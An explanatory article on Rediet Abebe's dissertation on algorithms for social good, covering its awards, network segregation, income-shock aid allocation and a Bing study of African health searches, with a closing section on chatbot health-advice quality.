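# Rediet Abebe's dissertation "Designing Algorithms for Social Good" and its recognition

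## What is the thesis about, and which awards did it win?

*Designing Algorithms for Social Good* is the doctoral thesis of Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist from Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It is about how algorithms can help people who have had little access to resources and information. Abebe wrote it at Cornell University under Jon Kleinberg and graduated on 21 December 2019. She was the first black woman to earn a computer science doctorate there, according to *Abebe will be first black woman to receive computer science Ph.D*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school. The thesis won the 2020 dissertation award from SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and an honorable mention from SIGecom, ACM's group for economics and computation.

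### Allocation and mechanism design

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out. An algorithm for allocating resources takes a list of the resources, a description of the possible recipients, and a goal, and produces a division of the resources. Suppose a city has 100 rent vouchers and 1,000 families who qualify. Officials need to estimate what a voucher would do for each family and choose a goal, such as preventing as many evictions as possible or protecting the family in most danger. Those goals can favour different families, and computation can't determine which goal is right. Once someone has chosen a goal, an algorithm can search for the best division, and it is sometimes possible to prove that no other division does better.

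This picture leaves out that the estimates often come from the people who want the goods. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules that lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome. If a university gives the last seat in a seminar to whichever student reports wanting it most, every student has a reason to exaggerate, and the reports become unreliable. Letting students choose in a random order removes the reason to lie but ignores how much each one wants the seat.

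Abebe worked on this problem as a doctoral student. In *Computational Perspectives on Social Good and Access to Opportunity*, a short summary of her research up to then, Abebe (2018) described a mechanism she designed with three colleagues for matching people to positions. It gives people an incentive to report their preferences truthfully. Its benchmark is the allocation with the highest Nash social welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. One person left with nothing makes the product zero, so maximizing it promotes some fairness as well as efficiency. No truthful mechanism can reach that allocation in this setting, but this one gives each person approximately the value they would have received from it, and it outperformed popular alternatives in experiments.

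The same summary covers two other lines of work. One takes a standard test of fairness, that nobody should prefer anyone else's share, and relaxes it so that people compare their shares only with those of their friends in a social network. The other studies whom a health campaign should reach first if some people will react badly to it.

### The programme of the thesis

On 27 January 2020, five weeks after graduating, Abebe gave a talk at Columbia University with the same title as the thesis. The abstract, in Columbia Engineering's *Designing Algorithms for Social Good* (2020), opens with three reasons why it is hard to help communities that institutions have long served badly: disadvantage has many sides, it is notoriously difficult to measure, and feedback loops reinforce it.

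Each of these complicates the design of an algorithm. If disadvantage has economic, social and cultural sides, ranking households by income will miss people whose disadvantage is social or cultural. Important factors can also be hard to measure. In an interview with the Center for Data Innovation, Abebe gave the example of HIV, where policymakers may struggle to help people if they have no good measure of how far stigma keeps information from spreading. Feedback means that a snapshot of a family's finances can understate the danger it is in, because a missed paycheck can lead to a late fee, which makes the next missed payment more likely.

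Abebe then divides the remedies into two types, allocating scarce resources and improving access to information, and names three applications. The first is households' vulnerability to income shocks (sudden financial losses, such as a medical bill), where the problem is how to divide limited aid among families. The second is unequal access to health information, which she and her colleagues studied using Bing searches by people in Africa. The third is social segregation.

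The talk's timing and the title it shares with the thesis make it a good guide to the overall programme. The SIGecom committee, which judged the thesis itself, described much the same concerns. But the talk's outline may not match the thesis chapter by chapter. For instance, the fairness and mechanism results in the 2018 summary do not appear in the Columbia abstract, so they may come from Abebe's doctoral years without being central to the thesis.

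### Social segregation

Segregation fits the programme because people hear about jobs, find support and get reliable information through the people they know. Homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, is hard to counter directly. In *Triadic Closure Alleviates Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2019) looked for a process already present in networks that works against it. They chose triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends. The choice is surprising because much earlier work assumed that friends of friends also tend to be similar, which would mean that triadic closure makes segregation worse.

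The argument for it is mostly counting. The model is a large random network of two equal groups, where two people in the same group are friends with probability *p* and two people in different groups with probability *q*. Homophily means that *p* is greater than *q*. Integration is the share of friendships that cross between the groups. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, that share is 25 percent. Suppose two randomly chosen people who share a friend, but are not friends themselves, become friends. A path of two friendships ends in the other group if exactly one step crosses, which happens with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent. Some of the pairs these paths connect are already friends, more often when they are in the same group, and excluding them raises the figure to about 44 percent. The new friendship is therefore more likely to cross than the existing ones, so integration goes up.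 Abebe and colleagues proved that this holds in any sufficiently large network of this kind with *p* greater than *q*.

By comparison, a new friendship between two randomly chosen people who are not yet friends would cross 56 percent of the time in the same example. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, the full version of the work, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, under homophily, triadic closure in this model improves on doing nothing but does worse than random introductions. Random introductions are a demanding standard, however. Triadic closure can do better than new ties that themselves favour similar people, provided the network is not too homophilous to begin with.

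In a growing network the case is stronger. Here each newcomer picks *s* similar and *d* dissimilar friends, then adds *f* friends of friends, a fraction *α* of them through the similar ones. With two groups, integration settles in the long run at

(*d* + (1 − *α*)*f*) / (*s* + *d* + 2(1 − *α*)*f*).

With *s* = 4, *d* = 1 and *α* = 0.9, that comes to 20 percent if newcomers add no friends of friends, and 29 percent if they add ten. The 2019 paper supported this formula with a heuristic argument and simulations. The 2022 paper derived it for any number of groups, using an approximation that tracks average behaviour. It also showed that, in this model, triadic closure still beats its baseline when the total number of ties per newcomer is fixed.

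The practical suggestion is to influence people's first ties, for example through dormitory assignments or the first contacts an online platform recommends to a new member, because later friendships build on them. In the 2022 analysis, however, a temporary intervention's effect on integration fades once newcomers go back to choosing friends as before.

In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that triadic closure amplifies homophily. The results differ because their model assumes people are as choosy about friends of friends as they are about strangers. When Abebe and colleagues removed that extra bias from a variant of the model, the effect reversed. Which assumption is right is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between settings. Abebe and colleagues tested their theory on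 more than 1.5 million papers from 2015 to 2020, mostly in computing, with fields of study as the groups and citations as the ties. The results closely matched the theory, though citations are rather weak evidence about how people choose friends. This test and the comparison with random introductions both appeared more than two years after the thesis, so the 2019 paper is a better guide to what the thesis itself could have contained on segregation.

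### The two dissertation awards

The SIGKDD award recognizes outstanding work by graduate students in data science, machine learning and data mining. The organisers of KDD 2020, the group's annual conference, announced the winners on 13 August 2020 in a press release, which Synced published as *KDD 2020 Honors Career Achievements in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (2020). Jingbo Shang of the University of California at San Diego was runner-up, with a thesis on building and mining networks of information from very large collections of text. The organisers noted that Abebe was the first female computer scientist in the Harvard Society of Fellows and was about to become an assistant professor at Berkeley. They also credited her with co-founding Mechanism Design for Social Good (MD4SG), a research community that applies algorithms and mechanism design to problems of access to opportunity.

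All of that concerns Abebe's career, and the organisers gave no technical reasons for choosing the thesis. The 2020 judges may have used criteria similar to those SIGKDD (2025) published for a later round, which were relevance to the field, originality, scientific significance, technical depth and presentation. Of the three applications, the study of health searches is closest to data mining in the ordinary sense.

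Abebe received an honorable mention for the 2019 ACM SIGecom *Doctoral Dissertation Award*, as did Eric Balkanski of Harvard. The winner was Hongyao Ma, also of Harvard, for *Mechanism Design for Coordinating Behavior*. The committee credited Abebe with bringing a new theme into algorithmic economics, namely how algorithms can widen access to opportunity for populations that have historically lacked it. It also praised the practical impact her work on measuring problems and designing interventions had through collaborations with NGOs and the public health community. It wrote that the thesis "offers the foundations of the emerging area" of Mechanism Design for Social Good (MD4SG).

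The committee honoured Abebe's thesis mainly for opening up a subject, and also for work that people outside the university had put to use. It named no single theorem or method of hers, as it did for the other two theses. It singled out Ma's method of pricing rides by place and time, which ridesharing platforms had adopted, and Balkanski's exponential speedup in a well-studied optimization problem.

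Some lists of Abebe's honours date the SIGecom mention to 2020, while SIGecom itself lists it under 2019. Both dates make sense if the group labels each award with the year before it is presented. This fits the case of Yannai Gonczarowski, whom SIGecom lists as its 2018 winner. According to Adams' *Congratulations to Yannai Gonczarowski on receipt of the ACM SIGecom Doctoral Dissertation*, a notice from an Israeli academic programme, the award included a plenary lecture at the group's 2019 conference. Abebe graduated ten days before the end of 2019, so a decision on that year's theses would probably have come in 2020.

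Some press coverage exaggerated the SIGKDD prize. Addis Insight's headline, *Rediet Abebe Wins World's Finest Dissertation Award*, has no basis in the award, which covers one field of computer science and comes with a plaque, a $2,500 cheque and free conference registration. The article also calls SIGKDD the world's largest computing organization, which describes its parent body, ACM, much better, and this confusion may have led to the exaggeration. ACM has a separate Doctoral Dissertation Award, worth $20,000 and open to theses from all of computer science and engineering. ACM (2020) gave the 2019 award to Dor Minzer of Tel Aviv University for work in complexity theory, with honorable mentions for Jakub Tarnawski and Jiajun Wu.

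MIT Technology Review also included Abebe in its 2019 list of 35 innovators under 35, but it was recognizing a project, not her dissertation. According to the magazine's own profile, *Rediet Abebe* (2019), she was chosen for the project on health searches that she began as an intern at Microsoft. Addis Insight instead attributed the honour to her part in founding MD4SG. The health-search project supplied one of the three applications in the Columbia talk, so the honour and the thesis overlap in subject.

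## How should limited aid be divided among families who face income shocks?

Many American assistance programmes, including food stamps, Medicaid and most housing aid, decide who qualifies mainly by income. But one family can be in much more danger than another with the same income if it has no savings and keeps getting medical bills or missing paychecks. In *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020) modelled this difference mathematically and asked how a planner with a fixed budget should respond to it. The paper came out a few months after the thesis and covers the first of the three applications in the Columbia talk, so it is probably close to what the thesis says.

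Part of the motivation came from the Poverty Tracker, a survey that follows about 2,300 New York families. *Poverty Tracker* (2016), its fall report, found that 86 percent of New Yorkers in hardship throughout a three-year period had suffered multiple financial shocks, as had 39 percent of those who reported no hardship. Counting shocks therefore isn't enough either, and a planner also needs to know what resources a family has to absorb them.

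### The model

Each family starts with a reserve *u* and adds *c* to it per unit of time, where *c* is income minus ordinary expenses. Every shock takes something away:

reserve at time *t* = *u* + *ct* − (all shocks so far).

Shocks arrive at random, at an average rate of *β* per unit of time, and their average size is *μ*, so the family loses *βμ* per unit of time on average. If its reserve drops below zero, the family is ruined, which stands for something like an eviction or the loss of a job. The ruin probability is the chance that the family is ever ruined.

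Suppose a family has 10 dollars left each week after expenses and faces shocks that cost 40 dollars on average. If a shock comes every five weeks on average, expected losses are 8 dollars a week and the family's reserve tends to grow, though several early shocks close together could still ruin it. If a shock comes every three weeks on average, expected losses are about 13.3 dollars a week. Actual losses approach that average over time, so the reserve shrinks by about 3.3 dollars a week and ruin is certain. A family that starts with 1,000 dollars will last around 300 weeks.

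The mathematics comes from insurance, where a company collects premiums steadily and pays claims that arrive at random. *On the Impact of Insurance on Households Susceptible to Random Proportional Losses* (2023) applies the same theory to households that lose a random proportion of their capital, and finds a similar condition. A household is certain to fall into poverty unless its capital grows fast enough between losses to make up for them.

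For a family with no starting reserve, and income above its expected losses, the ruin probability has a very simple form:

ruin probability = *βμ* / *c*.

If two families have equal incomes, only their average losses determine which is in more danger here. A family that loses 5 dollars a week in small amounts is in as much danger as one that loses 500 dollars every hundred weeks on average. Rare shocks leave more time to save but do more damage, and the two effects cancel.

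### Two goals and one procedure

Suppose the planner can raise families' incomes by a total of no more than the budget. Abebe and colleagues considered two goals. The min-sum objective minimizes the expected number of ruined families, and the planner can give some families extra weight. The min-max objective minimizes the ruin probability of the family most likely to be ruined.

For families without reserves, one procedure achieves either goal. It assigns every family a score and directs aid first to the family with the highest. That family's score falls as its income rises. Once its score equals the second-highest, both families receive aid, in amounts that keep their scores equal, until those scores match the third-highest. The process continues until the money runs out.

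Under min-max, the score is simply the ruin probability. Under min-sum, it is the amount by which the next dollar would reduce the expected number of ruined families. For a family with weight *w*, that starts at

*wβμ* / *c*²,

which is the weight times the ruin probability, divided by income. Income comes in a second time because an extra dollar is a bigger proportional raise for a poorer family. The procedure finds the true optimum because each further dollar to the same family does less good than the one before.

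In a small example, family A has an income of 10 and expected losses of 4, family B has an income of 20 and expected losses of 16, and the budget is 6. Neither family has a reserve, and both have a weight of one.

| Rule | Aid to A | Aid to B | Ruin probability of A | Ruin probability of B | Expected number ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Lowest income first | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
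| Min-max | 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.615 | 1.015 |
| Min-sum | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.00 |

If aid goes to the family with the lower income, A gets all 6, because it is still poorer than B afterward. Under min-max, B gets everything, because it would take 20 in aid to bring B's ruin probability down to A's. Under min-sum, the families start with equal scores, 4/100 and 16/400, so the planner helps both from the first dollar. B's income is twice A's, so B needs twice as much aid to keep the scores equal. The expected number of ruined families hardly differs between the three rules, but A's share of the budget ranges from nothing to all of it.

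Abebe and colleagues proved that, with more families, any two of the orderings by income, by ruin probability and by min-sum priority can be exact reverses of each other. If A's expected losses were 3 instead of 4, for instance, B would come first under min-sum despite having twice the income. But when the orderings by income and by ruin probability agree, the min-sum ordering with equal weights agrees with them too.

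They also proved that the gap between the optimum and a rule that ranks families by income or ruin probability alone can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of families. Suppose 100 families each have an income of 10, and the planner has a budget of 100. One family has expected losses of 9, and the others have almost none. A planner who sees only incomes can't tell them apart, and an even split leaves the family in danger with a ruin probability of 0.82. Giving that family the whole budget reduces it to 0.08, a tenfold improvement. These are worst cases and give little indication of how much a typical programme loses.

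### Lump sums and families with savings

Once families have reserves, the whole distribution of shock sizes matters, and there is usually no simple formula. One tractable case is when shock sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small shocks and few large ones. The ruin probability is then

(*βμ* / *c*) × *e*^(−(1/*μ* − *β*/*c*)*u*).

An income subsidy raises *c*, and Abebe and colleagues compare it to food stamps, which reduce a family's expenses every month. A wealth subsidy adds once to *u*, and they compare it to proposals for "baby bonds". Under min-sum, the families who should come first for an income subsidy aren't always those who should come first for a wealth subsidy. With a wealth subsidy, a lower income or more frequent shocks can move a family either up or down the list.

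The formula shows why. For a family with no reserve and ruin probability *ψ*, the first dollar of a lump sum reduces that probability at a rate of *ψ*(1 − *ψ*)/*μ*. For a given average shock size, this rate is largest when *ψ* is one half. A family almost sure to be ruined will soon use up a lump sum, and a family in little danger hardly needs one. If A's income in the earlier example were 11 instead of 10, and both families' shocks had the same average size, B would come first for an income subsidy and A for a lump sum. Abebe said in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A Computer Scientist Who Tackles Inequality Through Algorithms* (2021), that a promise to help the largest number of people does not settle decisions like this one.

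In the general problem, families can have any reserve and any kind of shock, and some can have expected losses above their income. Min-max remains easy to solve, using binary search. The planner guesses a maximum ruin probability, calculates how much aid each family needs to get down to it, and checks the total against the budget. With A and B as in the table, a guess of 0.60 requires 6.7 for B, which is over budget, and a guess of 0.65 requires 4.6, which is within it, so the answer lies between the two. Each guess halves the remaining range, so twenty guesses locate the answer to within one part in a million.

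Min-sum becomes much harder because the first dollars given to a family may now have no effect. A family with no reserve, an income of 10 and expected losses of 15 is certain to be ruined unless it receives more than 5. Small payments to many such families would save none of them, so the planner has to choose which families to lift past the threshold. This resembles the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Abebe and colleagues proved that minimizing a sum of functions that start flat in this way is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the exact optimum.

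An algorithm can still get as close to the best allocation as desired. It rounds each ruin probability up to the next step on a fine scale, then goes through the families one at a time, recording the least money needed to reach each possible total of the rounded probabilities. Finer steps give a better answer and take longer, but the running time grows at a manageable rate. The difficulty in using the model therefore comes from its inputs and assumptions rather than the computation.

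### Steady incomes and separate households

Abebe and colleagues acknowledged their model's main simplifying assumptions, which are that income arrives steadily, reserves are known, and families don't change how they spend or save in response to shocks or aid.

The first of these fits long-term job loss badly, because losing a job changes *c* itself for months or years. It also fits poorly with how people move in and out of poverty. Yera, Collyer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Snapshot*, used the Poverty Tracker to follow New Yorkers who had left poverty and found that a substantial share soon fell back into it. *The Anatomy of Household Shocks in Latin America* likewise cites evidence that about half of the region's poor households repeatedly enter and leave poverty. In the model, ruin either happens at some point or never does, so a family that recovers in a month counts the same as one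 that never recovers.

The model also assumes that shocks don't cause other shocks. A family with almost no savings is no more likely to get a late fee than one with more, even though the abstract of the Columbia talk listed feedback as one of three difficulties. Abebe evidently thought this needed more work. According to a profile by Paradise (2020), she and her team were using Poverty Tracker data to study how shocks compound and how to slow that process. In her slides for a 2020 talk, *Modeling the Dynamics of Poverty*, she also notes that shocks are "networked" and mentions saving circles as a form of social insurance.

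*Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis* (Papachristou and Kleinberg, 2021) studies aid in a network where people and businesses owe each other money. Anyone who can't pay in full pays each creditor a proportional part. If a shop defaults, its employees may miss their rent, and then their landlords are short as well. Choosing who should receive cheques of a fixed size is again NP-hard, and giving them to everyone below a wealth threshold performs poorly because it ignores how much rescuing one recipient helps others. For goals such as maximizing the total amount of debt paid, fast methods have guarantees under some conditions. But if the goal is to keep as many people as possible solvent, even getting reasonably close to the best allocation is intractable in the worst case. The positive approximation results in the 2020 paper therefore depend on treating families as separate.

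Aid can also affect other families through prices. *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (Park, 2026) studies discount coupons for a single good, which raise demand and can make the good more expensive for people without coupons. Under fairly broad conditions, the gain from including another group is larger when more groups already have coupons, so the exact best allocation can be computed quickly. Depending on supply and demand, that allocation may give coupons to everyone or only to some groups. Price effects matter more for aid like housing vouchers, where supply is limited, than for small cash payments.

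*Precarity* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2021) cited the income-shock model as a major influence and simulated households that decide how much to spend and save. The simulation used American data on income, wealth and expenses, and gave each household a run of favourable or unfavourable decisions, each worth 10 percent of its income. The same run of unfavourable decisions destabilized some income groups much more than others. The simulation represents household behaviour more realistically than the income-shock model does, but it offers no proofs about the best way to divide a budget.

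### Can a planner get the information?

The model requires each family's income, reserve, shock rate and average shock size. The reserve includes savings, which are fairly easy to record, but also the ability to borrow from a relative. The shock rate has to be predicted.

Abebe later looked for patterns in survey data that followed the same people over time. *Modeling the Dynamics of Poverty*, the abstract of her 2020 NeurIPS talk, presents this work alongside the model. She told Quanta Magazine that it is very hard to predict what leads someone into poverty, but that some shocks are more informative than others. Being stopped by the police or being a victim of crime was especially predictive of later poverty for men, while financial shocks such as a fall in income or benefits were more predictive for women. These are correlations, so preventing a particular shock might not prevent poverty.

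More recent work supports her caution about prediction. In October 2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* reported very low scores for many outcomes, including whether a young person had ever been stopped by the police.

Shocks that have already happened are easier to observe, and data on them can improve targeting. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) followed households in Colombia's social registry before, during and after the 2020 downturn, when 55 percent reported a job disruption. They simulated a cash programme for households in extreme poverty. The usual method, which estimates long-run income from things like housing and assets, wrongly excluded 30 percent of eligible households in 2019 and 35 percent in 2020. Updating the asset records made little difference, but adding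 data on job losses and other shocks reduced the exclusions and raised social welfare by 12 percent, on a measure that favours the poorest.

But a much cruder change, raising the eligibility line by 30 percent and paying each household less to stay within the budget, did better, increasing welfare by 21 percent. That advantage disappears under a welfare measure that gives less weight to the poorest. The comparison also changes if the government can't cut payments. Using shock data then raises welfare by 13 percent and spending by 8 percent, while widening eligibility raises welfare by 32 percent and spending by 36 percent. The study is good evidence for collecting data on shocks, but weaker evidence for ranking families by ruin probability, which depends on future shocks.

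In the World Bank paper *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu similarly found that poverty estimates fail in a crisis mainly because they lack information that responds to shocks, not because the statistical models are too rigid.

### When is individual prediction worth having?

Abebe's later work is more sceptical of individual targeting than the 2020 paper might suggest. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares directing aid by predicting each person's need with directing it by the averages for larger units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. In their model, individual prediction does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If some neighbourhoods are far worse off than others, a planner can learn most of what matters from where someone lives.

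This doesn't contradict the square-root result, because the 2020 model gives the planner exact information about every family for free, whereas the 2024 model includes a cost of targeting. The size of that cost in practice is open to dispute. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) objects that a fixed cost per person doesn't fit door-to-door outreach, where helping one more household is cheaper if it lives near others at risk, so the cost depends on how spread out the need is. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the comparison to planners with limited data, including those whose data is limited to protect privacy.

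Waiting for better data can mean that aid comes too late. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about people in each period while some of them drop out through events such as eviction or job loss. Suppose 100 people each have a 50 percent chance of dropping out in each period and another 100 each have a 10 percent chance. After three periods, about 12 of the first group and 73 of the second remain. The planner knows more about everyone who is left, but most of the people who needed help are gone, and they were also the easiest to identify. The ranking of those who remain can therefore get worse even as each individual prediction improves. High inequality or a large budget favours acting early.

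A planner may be able to act early on rough information. Deciding who gets help mainly requires knowing which side of the cut-off people fall on, so large errors far from the cut-off do little harm. The number of observations needed to estimate every effect to within an error *ε* normally grows with 1/*ε*². In the data examined in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026), a number that grows only with 1/*ε* was enough to come within a fraction *ε* of the best possible allocation, provided the planner could adjust the budget by up to two units of aid.

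## What did search queries reveal about health information needs in Africa?

Abebe aims to improve access to information as well as the division of aid. Health organisations that want to improve access to information need to know what people are trying to find out. They usually rely on surveys and interviews, which are slow and expensive and can miss questions that people are ashamed to ask. Someone who would never tell an interviewer that they hope to cure HIV with garlic may still search for this online.

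In *Using Search Queries to Understand Health Information Needs in Africa* (2019), Abebe, Hill and colleagues studied Bing searches about HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis from all 54 African countries. Together, the three diseases accounted for 22 percent of the disease burden in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers used "health information needs" to mean what people want to know about a disease, whether or not they can find a reliable answer. They first released the paper in 2018, the year before Abebe finished her thesis.

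### From searches to themes

The team collected searches from January 2016 to June 2017 that contained "HIV", "AIDS", "malaria", "TB" or "tuberculosis". Each record included the country and date, and some included the user's self-reported age and gender. The team removed personal details and dropped searches of one or two words. In a sample of 1,000 tuberculosis searches, 16.7 percent were unrelated to the disease, such as searches for "TB dresses" or four-terabyte drives. Filtering out common irrelevant phrases reduced this to 7 percent.

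The team sorted the searches with a topic model, a statistical method that finds themes from the words that occur together. It treats each search as a mixture of themes, and each theme as a list of words with different probabilities. If "garlic", "herbs" and "moringa" keep appearing in searches with "cure", the model will tend to put all four in one theme. People still have to name the themes and choose how many there should be. Unrelated subjects merge if there are too few themes, and the themes overlap if there are too many. The team tried numbers from 10 to 2,000 and, with the help of a health expert, settled on 100 themes for HIV/AIDS and 50 for each of the other diseases, which the expert then labelled.

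A theme's popularity is its average share of a search, with common searches counting for more. If four equally common searches are 80, 10, 0 and 10 percent about stigma, the popularity of stigma is 25 percent, even though only one search is mainly about it. If people made the first search three times as often as each of the others, the figure would be 43 percent.

### What people searched for

These are some of the themes for HIV/AIDS, with the spelling of the searches unchanged:

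| Theme | Share of HIV/AIDS searches | Typical search |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 2.28% | hiv swollen lymph nodes |
| Drugs | 0.85% | hiv drug therapy resistance |
| Natural cures | 0.74% | hiv garlic lemon honey |
| Breastfeeding | 0.66% | hiv mom can breast feed baby |
| Stigma | 0.46% | aids stigma in garissa |

The shares look small partly because there are 100 themes, so the average is 1 percent. Some subjects, including breastfeeding, are also spread over several themes. Comparing themes with each other is more informative. For example, natural cures were nearly as popular as drugs.

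Countries where a disease was more common tended to have a larger share of searches that named it. The rank correlation was 0.714 for HIV/AIDS, 0.402 for malaria and 0.462 for tuberculosis, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of countries matched exactly. Abebe and colleagues took this as reassurance that the searches were relevant. For HIV, the relationship persisted when they controlled for internet access, urbanisation, population and GDP.

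They did not control for language, which could explain part of it. HIV is most common in southern Africa, where many people search in English, and much rarer in North Africa. In a sample from one week in 2016, 61 percent of Egyptian searches, 55 percent of Algerian ones and 49 percent of Moroccan ones were not in English. The data don't include French searches for "VIH" or "SIDA".

Searches about stigma made up a larger share of HIV/AIDS searches in countries with higher HIV rates. The correlation was 0.473, so differences in HIV rates account for about 22 percent of the variation. Stigma was nearly twice as popular a theme in Botswana as in Lesotho, although their HIV rates are almost the same. Abebe and colleagues pointed to earlier research in which stigma discouraged people from getting tested and taking their medicine, which led to more infections.

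Much larger surveys now support that explanation. *The impact of HIV stigma and discrimination on HIV testing, antiretroviral treatment* (Doyle, Kuchukhidze and colleagues, 2026) pooled 124 surveys from 38 African countries. In communities where discriminatory attitudes were already common, each further 10 percent increase went with a 12 percent lower chance of having had a recent HIV test. Treatment and control of the virus were also lower. This is good evidence that stigma does harm, and it shows that surveys can capture a good deal of it, but it doesn't show that Bing searches measure stigma.

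The stigma theme is rather mixed. Its most typical words include "ethical", "legal", "workplace" and "pdf", and one typical search was about an ethical dilemma, so some of these searches probably came from students or health workers. Others were clearly personal, and VentureBeat's *How AI researchers used Bing search results to reveal disease knowledge gaps* gives the example "I'm HIV positive, can my boss fire me?" Countries with more HIV presumably also teach more about it, which could produce the same correlation without any difference in stigma.

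Searches differed by age and gender in mostly unsurprising ways. Women searched relatively more about breastfeeding and pregnancy, and men more about news of a cure. Women and people aged 18 to 24 showed more interest in stigma, and people aged 35 to 49 in natural cures. People aged 35 to 49 also searched relatively more about drugs, so there is no sign that interest in natural cures replaced interest in medicine. All these patterns are weak. The strongest correlation, between being male and searching for news of a cure, was 0.133. The correlation between being 18 to 24 and searching about stigma was 0.032, which explains about 0.1% of the variation.

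Natural cures were relatively popular in Malawi and Botswana and unpopular in Mozambique. The result for Mozambique may partly reflect language, because the country's official language is Portuguese and the words that define the theme are English.

### The quality of the answers

For HIV/AIDS searches made in June 2017, the team also had the first ten results, the links people clicked and the time they spent. For each theme, they took the 30 most typical searches and looked at the top result for each search. Three research assistants with graduate training in medicine or public health rated every page from 1 to 5, based on its relevance, accuracy and objectivity.

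Pages returned for natural cures averaged 1.45, compared with 3.99 for drugs, 4.22 for stigma and 4.36 for breastfeeding. This gap is probably the study's most useful result for a health organisation, because it identifies people who are asking about treatment and getting bad answers.

How people phrase their searches may explain much of it. One typical search asked for testimonials about colloidal silver, and a search engine that matches words is likely to return testimonials. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) found a similar pattern in TikTok searches about breast cancer, though not in Africa. In searches meant to represent people noticing a symptom, 54 percent of relevant results contained possible misinformation when the wording reflected alternative medicine, compared with 6 to 7 percent when the wording was medical.

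Reliable pages may also be scarcer for natural cures than for drugs. Abebe and colleagues ran the typical searches on the websites of the World Health Organization, UNAIDS and two American health agencies. The searches about drugs returned roughly five to seven times as many pages as those about natural cures. These counts are crude, because the average search about natural cures matched more than 56,000 pages on one of the American sites, and few of those can have answered the question.

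People who searched for natural cures for HIV clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results. They may have given up because the pages were poor. Other possible explanations in the paper are that they found what they wanted sooner, or that different kinds of people make these searches. The results for malaria and tuberculosis count against the idea that poor pages made people give up. People searching for natural cures for malaria were also less active, even though the pages they got were no worse than those on symptoms, testing or epidemiology. Those searching for natural cures for tuberculosis got worse pages but were not less active.

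The main finding, that searches for natural cures return worse pages, holds for HIV and tuberculosis but not clearly for malaria. The paper's main text describes the quality ratings for malaria and tuberculosis as similar to those for HIV, although its appendix reports no clear difference for malaria, possibly because some effective malaria drugs, such as quinine, originally came from plants, so a search for a plant remedy can lead to sound medical information.

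The study also did not compare African results with those elsewhere, so it can't show whether people in Africa get worse answers to the same question. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) did find such a difference on YouTube, where automated accounts searching for COVID-19 topics were shown significantly more misinformation in South Africa than in the United States.

### Chatbots and local languages

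Many people now ask a chatbot such questions instead. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in four countries, including 2,976 health conversations from Nigeria. An AI judge rated 20.6 percent of the Nigerian conversations as high-risk. As on Bing, quality depended heavily on the subject. Across the four countries, 40 to 48 percent of conversations about managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those seeking general health information.

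In a small sample of high-risk Nigerian conversations, 31 percent still contained a harmful treatment or remedy, a category that includes unsafe doses as well as pseudoscience. The volunteers were crowdworkers, who are not typical of Nigerians, and the ratings measure risk rather than actual harm.

The Bing study relied on English, so it also doesn't show what happens to people who ask in an African language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models 12 questions in both English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The questions covered malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease, including one on each disease about whether a traditional remedy would be enough. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

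Five small models that can run without an internet connection averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model from Google scored 2.00 and 1.75. The exact figures matter little with so few questions, but the small models' gap between the two languages is large, and these are the models that people with poor internet access are most likely to use.

### Whose searches, and what do they mean?

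Abebe and colleagues put internet coverage at 31 percent of Africa's population, and only some of those people used Bing. Women, older people, rural families and people who read poorly have less access to the internet, so the data are most likely to miss people who may have few other sources of health information. Of the users who gave a gender, 54 percent were men. The age profile matched the population well between 20 and 49, but not beyond. The paper doesn't give the total number of searches, and the data belong to Microsoft, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

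A search is also weak evidence of what someone believes or needs. A person who looks up garlic and HIV may believe that garlic cures HIV, doubt it, or want to talk a relative out of the idea. Some searches reflect only curiosity. Gossip about celebrities with HIV made up 0.95 percent of the HIV/AIDS searches, about twice the share for stigma.

News can drive searches as well. *Ebola data from the internet* found that Bing searches about Ebola followed the number of news articles more closely than the number of cases, even in the worst-hit countries. *Lenacapavir and the unfinished work of HIV prevention literacy in Nigeria*, which examined Google searches for a new HIV prevention drug in 2026, warns that brief peaks may reflect media coverage or the drug's rollout rather than demand. Both papers concern changes in searches over time, so they don't undermine the finding that people ask about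 stigma and natural cures, but they make it risky to rank needs by how often people search. Abebe told VentureBeat that the results are "more a guideline" and should never replace data that health workers collect directly.

### Use by health officials

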